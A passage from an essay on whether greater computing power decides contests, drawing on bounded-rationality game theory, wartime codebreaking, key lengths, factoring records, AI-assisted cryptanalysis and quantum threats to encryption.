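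*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) describes a game in which the lead depends on speed instead of memory. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. Standard game theory ignores the time that computing takes, so it predicts that Bob always wins. In the paper, each player's payoff instead shrinks with every operation the player's computer performs. A faster computer has the same effect as more patience, because the player loses less of the payoff per operation. If a payoff halves every second, a player with a million operations per second loses about a millionth of it per operation, while a player with a trillion loses about a trillionth.

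Who wins depends on how fast the work of factoring grows with the number's length. Suppose factoring an n-digit number took n³ steps. At a million operations per second, Alice can write about a million digits in a second, so Bob needs 10¹⁸ steps to factor her number. If he can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, he factors it within about a second and wins.

Suppose twenty years of Moore's Law make both computers a thousand times faster. Alice now sends a billion digits, and Bob needs 10²⁷ steps, which take him more than 11 days at 10²¹ operations per second. By then his payoff has shrunk to nothing, so Alice wins even though Bob's computer is still a trillion times faster than hers. For Bob to keep winning, his speed would have to grow as the cube of hers.

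Fortnow and Santhanam proved a general version of this. They let Bob's speed be Alice's speed raised to any fixed power. If no polynomial-time method can factor a fair share of the numbers that Alice can quickly generate, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins, whatever the power. There is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins, but Fortnow and Santhanam think Alice would naturally steer towards the one in which she wins, because she moves first. Most experts believe that factoring is hard in this sense on ordinary computers, and the security of some ciphers depends on it.

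### What a coin can do

A big enough computer can predict Hibbard's programs because they follow fixed rules, but it can't predict a player who chooses by tossing a coin. Hibbard's game is a version of matching pennies, in which each player puts down a coin showing heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner £1.

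Let the weaker player show heads with probability q and let the stronger player, as the matcher, show heads with probability p. The chance of a match is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the weaker player tosses a fair coin, q is ½ and the expression becomes p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which equals ½ whatever p is. The stronger player wins half the rounds on average, however much computing power it uses to choose p. Each player can therefore guarantee an average of £0 per round, which is the value of the game. Hibbard makes the same point about his own game, where a truly random player wins half the rounds no matter what the opponent does.

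The stronger player can gain only if the weaker player's choices differ from fair coin flips. If it finds that the weaker player shows heads 60% of the time, it can always show heads, win 60% of the rounds and gain an average of 20p per round. If it can predict every move, it wins the whole £1 stake each round, which is the most any computer can win.

The minimax theorem gives the same guarantee for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Each side has a strategy, often a mixed one, that secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. That value isn't always an even split, since some games favour one side. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, generalised the theorem to zero-sum games in which strategies also have costs, such as the computing they require.

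But a weaker player first has to find the strategy. In matching pennies this takes no computing. In LetsPlay it takes more computing power than the weaker player has, and in chess nobody has found it. Someone who picks chess moves by tossing coins will lose quickly, because being unpredictable doesn't help a player who doesn't know which moves are good.

Players can also use up a prize by competing for it. In another of Fortnow and Santhanam's games, each player writes down a whole number and the larger number wins a pot of money. If computing time doesn't affect payoffs, this game has no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by writing a larger number. When computing time reduces payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in which both players spend so long writing enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to zero. High-frequency traders who keep paying for faster equipment to win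 the same profits have a milder version of this problem.

### When randomness is scarce

Suppose the weaker player can toss a coin in only a fraction r of the rounds, and the stronger player predicts all the others. The stronger player then wins 1 − r/2 of the rounds on average. It wins 95% if one round in ten is random, and 75% if one in two is.

People find it surprisingly hard to act randomly, even for large prizes. Halpern and Pass describe a study by Walker and Wooders of professional tennis players, who have to vary the side they serve to. The players switched sides too often to be random, which an attentive opponent could in principle exploit. Halpern and Pass suggest that randomising well takes effort, which isn't worthwhile if the opponent would also need effort to find the pattern.

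Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show that a penalty for computation can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose that a player loses 2 points for running a program that randomises and 1 point for running one that doesn't. Any randomising player can then save a point by always playing the move that beats the opponent's most likely choice, and will do at least as well in the game. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one of them can gain by changing its move, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no extra penalty and the players choose from a finite set of programs.

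A player who is short of random numbers can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random to anyone with limited compute. By definition, no program whose size and running time are below some limit T can guess the next bit from the earlier ones with a probability above ½ + ε, where ε is small. In matching pennies for £1 with ε = 0.001, an opponent below the limit could gain at most 0.2p per round on average.

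Halpern and Pass apply this to tennis. The server has only a few random bits and stretches them with a pseudorandom generator, and the receiver loses a little utility for any attempt to predict the serve. In equilibrium the receiver doesn't try, because the tiny improvement over guessing wouldn't make up for that loss.

Above the limit, this protection fails almost completely. Suppose the weaker player tosses a coin 20 times, uses the results as a seed and plays 1,000 rounds of matching pennies with the output. There are about a million possible seeds. An opponent who knows the generator and can run it on all of them discards every seed that doesn't fit the moves so far. Each round eliminates about half of the remaining wrong seeds, so after about 20 rounds hardly any are left, and the opponent wins nearly all of the other 980. Hibbard proved more generally that an opponent with enough compute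 eventually beats any pseudorandom player.

If the weaker player tosses a coin 40 times instead of 20, the number of possible seeds rises from about a million to about a trillion. The stronger player then needs a million times as much compute, unless a flaw in the generator allows a shortcut. Each additional toss doubles the number of seeds, so if the stronger player's compute doubles every two years, the weaker player can keep up by adding one toss every two years.

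Nobody has proved that secure generators of this kind exist, but their existence follows from conjectures that certain problems are hard, such as factoring the product of two large primes. A weaker player who uses one instead of real coin tosses therefore takes the risk that the opponent has enough compute to try every seed, or has an unknown method of avoiding the search.

### When more computing power hurts

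The players in matching pennies want opposite things. Many rivals also share some interests, such as avoiding a collision or a war, and in such cases a better computer can leave its owner worse off.

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives an example set in 2040. Two players receive a large number, and each must decide whether to factor it. Both benefit if either of them does, but each would prefer the other to do it. The table shows player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

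| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 doesn't | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

At first, player 2 has a quantum computer that can factor the number and player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't. Player 2 knows this and has to factor the number to avoid losing 10. Player 1 does nothing and gets 3.

If player 1 also gets a quantum computer, the old outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are two new ones. In one, player 1 factors and player 2 does nothing, and in the other, each factors with probability 11/13. Player 1's expected payoff is only 1 in both. The new computer can't raise player 1's payoff above 3 and may reduce it to 1, so Seeman concludes that player 1 would refuse it even if it were free.

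Player 1 can't protect itself by accepting the computer and leaving it switched off. Player 2 did the work only because player 1 was unable to. Once player 1 is able to, player 2 can refuse and hope that player 1 gives in first. The loss therefore depends on player 2 knowing about the new computer. Seeman cites a parallel result by Neyman about information: learning something can't reduce a player's equilibrium payoff if the other players don't know that the player has learned it. By analogy, a secret computer should be safer for its owner than a public one.

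The loss that is only possible in Seeman's quantum example is certain in another of his games. Player 1 has one option that is always best, and player 2's best reply to it gives player 1 a payoff of 3. A subsidy of 2 points for player 1's other option makes that option best instead. Player 2 adjusts, and player 1 gets 0 in the only equilibrium, even with the subsidy. Cheaper computing could act as such a subsidy if one option required more computing than the other.

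Weakness can also be an advantage in repeated games. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) examines a player limited to finite automata against an opponent with unlimited compute. The unlimited player has a strategy that is best against any automaton, but the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" it. In a repeated version of the factoring example, for instance, the weaker player could choose an automaton that never factors, knowing that the opponent will make the best of whatever it faces. The opponent works out that nothing will change the automaton's behaviour and factors every time.

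In Halpern and Pass's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheaper memory can hurt both players. In each round, the two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Suppose they play 50 rounds and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before.

If memory is free, each player does best to defect in the last round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since both will defect in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the 49th, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium they defect throughout, and each scores −52.6 points.

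Now suppose that a player loses 1 point for using any memory. Both players can use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. This takes no memory in Halpern and Pass's model, because each player receives the opponent's last move as an input. A player could improve on tit for tat only by defecting in the last round, which would gain 0.15 points. But that requires counting the rounds, and using memory to count would lose the player 1 point. Both players therefore cooperate to the end and get 52.6 points each.

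| Who has free memory | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Player 1 only | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Both players | −52.6 | −52.6 |

If only player 1 has free memory, it cooperates until the last round and then defects. Player 1 gains 0.15 points from this computational advantage, and player 2 loses about 0.6. If player 2 then gets free memory too, both lose more than 100 points. Charging players for memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

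Such losses can't happen when the players' interests are completely opposed. Seeman proved that in a two-player constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, a player can't be hurt by an improvement that doesn't lower its payoff in any outcome. The opponent was already holding that payoff as low as possible, so it has no harsher response. Gilboa and Samet also found nothing for the weaker player to exploit in zero-sum games. In these games the unlimited player can hold the automaton's payoff as low as any opponent could, which in matching pennies means the automaton loses every round.

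But Seeman's guarantee can fail if both players also pay for their own computing, because their payoffs then no longer add up to a constant. In one of his examples, a player's payoff falls from 2.5 points to 2 when that player's computing costs fall. Whether more computing power can hurt a player therefore depends on what the rivals can still lose jointly.

### Agents that can pretend to be weaker

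Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, studied what happens when two AI agents have almost the same computing power. In their model, each agent commits in advance to a sequence of moves that repeats forever, and its computing power is the maximum length of the repeating pattern. Li and Deng first require each agent to use a pattern of exactly that length.

In a game of matching pennies, suppose the matcher repeats a pattern of length 2 (heads, tails) and its opponent repeats one of length 3 (heads, tails, tails). Over six rounds, each move in one pattern meets each move in the other exactly once, and each agent wins three rounds. The matcher has a reason to switch, because always showing tails would win it four of the six rounds. But as the patterns get longer, the agents can choose them so that the gain from switching shrinks towards zero.

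Li and Deng proved that if both agents' power keeps growing and always differs slightly, such as n and n + 1, they can reach a stable outcome in every finite two-player game. In matching pennies, each then wins close to half the rounds, so the slightly stronger agent gains almost nothing. If the agents' patterns are the same length, they line up round after round, so an agent that wins no more than half the rounds can change its pattern to win all of them. It gains at least half the rounds however powerful the agents become, so matching pennies has no stable outcome in this case.

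Li and Deng then let the agents pretend to be weaker by using shorter patterns than they could. With this option, matching pennies has no stable outcome, whatever the difference in power, because one agent can always gain at least a third of the rounds by changing its pattern. The agent with the longer pattern can always switch to one of the opponent's length and win every round. If it was winning less than two-thirds of them, it gains more than a third. If it was winning at least two-thirds, the opponent was winning a third or less and can reverse all its own moves to win at least two-thirds.

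Li and Deng call this constant readjustment "trade" and suggest that markets full of identical AI agents might be more active than classical theory predicts. "Trade" is a loose term here, since nothing changes hands in matching pennies. The instability also depends on agents that choose a fixed pattern before play begins and can't randomise. If each agent could toss a fair coin in every round, neither could gain by doing anything else, however long a pattern its computer could store.

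## Codes and codebreaking

The best historical support for premise 1, that the side with more compute wins contests, comes from codebreaking. In the Second World War, British machines tested German cipher settings far faster than clerks could, so the Allies were able to read much of Germany's secret traffic. In modern cryptography, though, faster computers mostly help the people who keep secrets.

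### Enigma and the Bombe

German forces enciphered most of their radio messages with Enigma, a machine like a typewriter. Wheels called rotors replaced each letter with another and turned with every keystroke, and a plugboard also swapped pairs of letters. With three rotors chosen from five and ten plugboard cables, there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings. A machine that tested a million settings a second would have needed five million years to try them all.

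The Bombe, which Alan Turing designed in 1939 and Gordon Welchman soon improved, avoided most of that search. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, first guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the heading of a weather report. For each rotor position, the Bombe assumed one plugboard connection and followed its consequences through the guessed phrase. If every possible connection led to a contradiction, the position was wrong and the machine moved on. It stopped at the few remaining positions, which staff checked by hand.

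This method removed the Enigma plugboard's 150 trillion arrangements from the search, leaving about a million rotor settings. Faster machinery alone would have needed 47 doublings of speed to shorten the search as much.

The codebreakers also relied on German mistakes and stolen documents. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors in 1932 with the help of papers that a German official had sold to French intelligence. For a critical period after May 1940, when the Germans changed their procedures, Bletchley Park got into Enigma mainly because lazy operators chose predictable settings or barely moved the rotors from the day's starting position. The Germans could have kept the Allies out by enforcing good procedures.

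The German navy was more careful, and Bletchley Park made little progress with its messages until the British captured codebooks from German ships in 1941. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth rotor to each machine, which took very little effort but multiplied the Bombe's search by 26. The codebreakers could not read most of the U-boats' messages for ten months, until they received codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine.

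### Colossus

The German high command used a different machine, the Lorenz, for its teleprinter messages. In August 1941 an operator sent a long message twice with the same settings but small changes to the text. The British used this mistake to recover about 3,700 characters of key, and by January 1942 they had deduced the structure of the machine without ever having seen one.

Bill Tutte then found a statistical test for the starting positions of two of its twelve wheels. At the correct positions, a certain pattern appeared slightly more often than chance would predict. Testing each of the 41 × 31, or 1,271, combinations meant counting through the entire message. The electronic computer Colossus, which began work in February 1944, read 5,000 characters a second, so it could test every combination on a 10,000-character message in about 42 minutes. Staff in another section finished the decryption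 largely by hand. Bletchley Park had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war.

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four, though nobody can test that estimate. Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, calls the codebreakers' contribution "vital but not determinative" and gives much of the credit to the organisation around the machines, which turned decrypted messages into timely intelligence. The Germans also read the main British convoy cipher for long periods until mid-1943, without anything comparable to a Bombe. Machines gave the Allies an advantage, but only against ciphers in which people had already found weaknesses.

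### What one more key bit costs

A modern cipher such as AES, the standard for encrypting data, scrambles a message with a secret key of k bits. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker can do no better than brute force, trying up to 2ᵏ keys. A cipher's security level is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations the best known attack needs, so a cipher with no flaw has a security level of k bits.

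Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user. AES encrypts data in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, so the longer key gives the user 40% more work and the attacker 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to try.

If attackers' compute doubles every two years, the keys they can break by brute force get one bit longer every two years. Going from 2⁸⁰ operations to 2¹²⁸ takes 48 doublings, or 96 years. A lead over other attackers also helps little, because r times the compute adds only log₂ r bits. An agency with a million times its rival's compute can break keys about 20 bits longer.

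Bitcoin miners provide a sense of scale, since together they reached about 10²¹ attempts a second in 2025. (Their chips can't test cipher keys, but an attempt takes a broadly similar amount of work.)

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try all at 10²¹ a second | Energy at one bit erasure per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 72 millionths of a second | 0.0002 joules |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 20 minutes | 3,500 joules |
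| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 billion years | 10¹⁸ joules |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ years | 3.4 × 10⁵⁶ joules |

The last column assumes that testing a key erases a single bit at Landauer's minimum energy for room temperature, which greatly understates the energy an attacker would need. The Sun puts out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Even then, a full search of 256-bit keys would use the Sun's entire output for about 2.8 × 10²² years, and the Sun will last only about 10¹⁰ years.

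For 128-bit keys, the same minimum is only about three days of the world's electricity. Their protection comes from real machines using far more energy than that. At the efficiency of good mining chips, the search would take tens of millions of years of the world's electricity. Physics alone rules out the 256-bit search, unless the attacker has a reversible computer, which needn't erase bits.

### A key length that stayed fixed

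Longer keys help only if users adopt them. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 with a 56-bit key. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that year that a machine costing $20 million could try every key in about a day.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys in nine days. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of them. The search was practical because hardware had improved for 21 years while DES's key length stayed the same, even though DES had no disastrous mathematical flaw.

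Triple DES repaired this weakness by running the cipher three times with different keys. This triples the user's work but raises the work of the best practical attack from about 2⁵⁶ operations to about 2¹¹². If computing power doubles every two years, attackers would need 112 years to make up the extra 56 bits. AES replaced DES as the standard in 2001, but banks and other users kept using Triple DES for another two decades.

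### Public keys and factoring

Some ciphers have better attacks than brute force. People who have never met can't share a secret key in advance, so they use public-key systems, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. In RSA, the most familiar of these systems, the published key contains the product N of two large primes. Anyone who can factor N can work out the secret key.

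Trying every possible factor of a 2,048-bit N would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. The general number field sieve, the best known method for ordinary computers, is much faster. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 91, both 10² and 3² leave a remainder of 9, so 91 divides 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3), which gives the factors 7 and 13. For a large N, such pairs are too rare to find directly, so the sieve collects billions of partial matches and combines them by solving an enormous system of equations.

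RSA keys therefore must be much longer than AES keys for the same protection. A 1,024-bit RSA key has a security level of about 80 bits, a 2,048-bit key about 112 and a 3,072-bit key about 128. Elliptic-curve systems, which rest on a different mathematical problem, reach the 128-bit level with a 256-bit key because nobody has found a comparable shortcut for solving that problem on ordinary computers.

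Longer RSA keys also slow the user down, but much less than they slow the attacker. Doubling the length from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes decryption about 8 times slower and factoring about 4 billion times harder. Suppose both sides' computers become a thousand times faster over twenty years. A 2,048-bit key then loses about ten bits of security, but the user can switch to a 20,480-bit key and decrypt as fast as before. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, the longer key adds about 186 bits of security.

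The public factoring records give an idea of what attackers can do.

| Year | Length of the number factored |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 426 bits |
| 1999 | 512 bits |
| 2005 | 663 bits |
| 2009 | 768 bits |
| 2020 | 829 bits |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits |

Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, set the 862-bit record with a known method. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he moved the heavy calculations to graphics chips (GPUs), and AI programming agents helped optimise the code. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, or roughly $414,000, and Lu estimated that he had made the sieving stage ten times cheaper than in the best previous public effort. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

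Neither result brings 2,048-bit keys within reach, as Ivezic (2026) also points out in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. By the formula for the sieve, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 90 billion times as much work as factoring Lu's. At his prices, that would cost about $37 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual output. If costs halved every two years, the price would take about 73 years to fall to $414,000.

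### How an old forecast turned out

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul tried to forecast safe key lengths in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They took the protection that DES offered in 1982 as adequate for business and calculated the key lengths that would offer the same protection in later years. They assumed that compute per dollar would double every 18 months, attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and better factoring methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. On these assumptions, a 1,024-bit RSA key would be adequate until about 2002 and a 2,048-bit key until about 2022.

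Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, 24 years after the first of those dates. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because Lenstra and Verheul built in a margin. DES lasted 16 years beyond 1982 before a public machine broke it, and the same delay would have put the first public factoring of a 1,024-bit key in about 2018.

Comparing rates of progress is fairer. Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions imply that attackers gain about 1.4 bits of work a year against RSA. Between 1999 and 2026 the public factoring record rose from 512 to 896 bits, which, by the formula, equals about 18 bits of extra work, or 0.7 a year. Public attacks have therefore advanced half as fast as expected. Factoring methods improved less than Lenstra and Verheul assumed, and the people who set public records don't have the budgets of intelligence agencies, whose results are secret.

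Users could easily act on the cautious forecast. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped approving new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013, well before anyone had publicly factored such a key. It still accepts 2,048-bit keys but plans to phase out RSA altogether because of quantum computers.

### Messages that an enemy has already recorded

A user can lengthen the key for tomorrow's messages but not for a message that an enemy recorded yesterday. The recording keeps its original security level while the enemy's compute grows. If an attacker can manage 2ᵃ operations today and a message needs 2ˢ, the wait at the pace of Moore's Law is

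2 × (s − a) years.

Anyone who stored DES messages in 1980 could read them cheaply by the end of the century. If computing power doubles every two years, an attacker who can now manage 2⁸⁰ operations would have to wait 96 years to read a message with a 128-bit key. Few secrets matter for that long, so a new method of attack, which could come at any time, is a bigger worry for stored messages than steady hardware growth.

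The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

Unlimited computing power doesn't help against a one-time pad, just as it doesn't help against fair coin tosses in matching pennies. A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length, used only once. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some key, so an attacker who tries every key gets every possible message and can't tell which is real. But the users must deliver and guard a key as long as all their messages combined. Soviet officials reused some pages of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers were still working through the recorded telegrams in 1980.

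AES avoids the problem of delivering a long key by stretching a short one, just as a pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed to protect a weaker player. But AES is safe only as long as nobody finds a shortcut for breaking it.

### When the mathematics changes

A mathematical shortcut can help a codebreaker more than decades of faster hardware. In 2022 two researchers in Leuven broke SIKE, a public-key system that had survived years of expert review, and recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Before their discovery, even a supercomputer would have been no use to an attacker.

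An attack on RSA published in 2026 shows the effect in bits. Researchers from San Diego and Nancy found a way to forge signatures without factoring the key. It works only on "raw" RSA, where a device signs any number it receives, and the attacker must first send it billions of numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the resulting security levels.

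| RSA key | Level against factoring | Level against the new attack | Moore's Law needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 80 | 65 | 30 years |
| 2,048 bits | 112 | 90 | 44 years |
| 3,072 bits | 128 | 105 | 46 years |
| 4,096 bits | 144 | 119 | 50 years |

The researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key. According to *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, the main computation took 1,380 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) on a university cluster, while factoring the key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. The attack doesn't affect most web traffic, because most of it doesn't use raw RSA.

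AI may give compute a new role in codebreaking, because more compute can produce models that are better at mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack that one of its models had found on HAWK, a proposed signature system. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA cheaper. Keys of 2,048 bits or longer remain secure.

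A more publicised result shows how far a mathematical advance can be from a working attack. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new encryption standards depend on such problems. The algorithm beats earlier ones when the lattices are large enough. At the sizes people use, though, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of independent cryptographers. CIRG expects improvements but can't say whether they will ever threaten the standards.

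Two days later the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published work. The details remain secret. A joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Rumours that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA are unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, so the agency probably doesn't believe that factoring has become easy.

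An attack on a cipher is worth much more to its finder if it stays secret, because once it is published, anyone can use it and defenders can move to another cipher. Bletchley Park depended on the Germans continuing to trust Enigma, and a side that uses its knowledge too openly may lose the advantage.

### What a quantum computer would change

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For a few problems, including factoring, they can run algorithms that take far fewer steps than present machines need.

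Peter Shor found the factoring algorithm in 1994. It looks for the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. Some starting numbers fail, and the algorithm then tries another. When the number to be factored is large, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can find it by making the wrong answers cancel out.

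The work of a quantum attack grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimate that factoring an n-bit number takes about 0.3n³ Toffoli gates, which are basic operations on three qubits. For 2,048 bits, that is about 2.6 billion, or 2³¹, compared with 2¹¹² operations for the sieve. Doubling the key's length makes both the attack and the user's decryption take 8 times as long, so a longer key no longer slows the attacker more than the user. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve systems.

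Grover's algorithm, from 1996, gives a much smaller speedup to brute-force search. It finds a k-bit key in about 2^(k/2) steps, so doubling the key length restores the original protection. Even a 128-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ sequential steps, or almost 600,000 years at an optimistic microsecond per step. Splitting the search among ten thousand machines would make it only a hundred times faster. Unlike RSA, which must be replaced, AES therefore needs at most a longer key.

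Today's qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. Estimates of the number required have fallen quickly.

| Date of estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| October 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
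| October 2026 | Bitcoin's 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The 2025 figure comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), which cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,399 but used more gates. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes hardware designed to suppress one of the two main types of error, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower qubit count, using yet another kind of qubit. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about a seventieth of the gates in the 2025 estimate for RSA.

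All these designs exist only on paper. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* notes that no quantum computer able to break widely used public-key systems is known to exist. But the estimates fell because algorithms and error correction improved, so a forecast based on qubits per machine would have missed the fall.

The quantum computer's threat to encryption has little to do with raw speed. The machine in the 2025 estimate would factor its target number in under a week, using 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. That is just over 10,000 gates a second, which would rank it far behind a phone if compute were measured only in operations per second. An H100 chip performs roughly 100 billion times as many operations a second, yet it could not factor the same number in the lifetime of the universe.

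### The move to new ciphers

NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography in 2024. These methods run on ordinary computers and rest on problems for which no practical quantum attack is known. After 2030, NIST will deprecate the public-key methods that quantum computers could break, and after 2035 it will disallow them, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The most sensitive US federal systems must use quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* reports that Google, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare aim to finish migrating by 2029.

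NIST estimates that earlier changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years. Such a delay is more serious when adversaries can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. The mathematician Michele Mosca suggested adding the years a migration takes to the years a secret must last. If the total is longer than the wait for a quantum computer, some secrets will be exposed while they still need protection. An organisation that starts in 2026, takes ten years to migrate and needs ten years of secrecy is exposed to any such machine that arrives before 2046. Some experts see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026).

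Cloudflare says 73% of human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, but many organisations don't know all the places they use cryptography. One consultant cited by The Korea Times puts the cost of migrating at 2.5% to 5% of a year's IT budget, spread over several years. For a large bank that is a lot of money, but far less than an attacker would save if the bank didn't migrate.

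### Compute against a number the defender chooses

Premise 1 treats a contest as one side's compute against the other's. In codebreaking, the attacker's chance of success depends mostly on the attacker's compute and the key length the defender chose. An attacker who makes C attempts at a k-bit key succeeds with probability C/2ᵏ, up to a maximum of 1, whatever the defender's compute. At the speed of all the world's Bitcoin miners, a year of guessing at a 128-bit key has about one chance in 11 billion of success, and four times that compute raises the chance to about four in 11 billion.

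The ratio form of the contest function fits board games well but fails badly for codes. A person with a phone can keep a message secret from a government that has a billion times as much compute. Premise 1 is therefore false for a sound cipher with a long enough key, and Moore's Law makes the premise harder to defend, because cheap chips let phones run such ciphers.

More computing power breaks a cipher when the defender keeps a short key for too long, as with DES, or when a flaw shrinks the search to one that only the larger machine can finish, as with Enigma and the Lorenz. This advantage lasts only until the other side notices and changes its cipher, though messages already recorded stay exposed. An attacker who can't break the cipher can instead attack the software on a user's phone, where messages must appear in plain text to be read.

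## Computing power in war

Someone using a cipher can choose a key too long for any computer to search. Armies rarely have such an easy defence, so the premise that the side with more compute wins may seem more plausible in war than in codebreaking.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil made the clearest early case for the advantage of computing power in war in an October 1993 column for *Library Journal*. His evidence was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Kurzweil thought the coalition would have had the same result by advancing in any direction, because its computers gave it total control of the battlefield. Its commander had won praise for attacking around the Iraqi flank.

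The Gulf War was less computerised than he suggested. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) report in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that only 8% of the munitions US forces used were precision weapons. The share rose to 29% for NATO in Kosovo and 68% in Iraq in 2003. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks in 1991, but Iraq kept firing from them almost until the end of the war.

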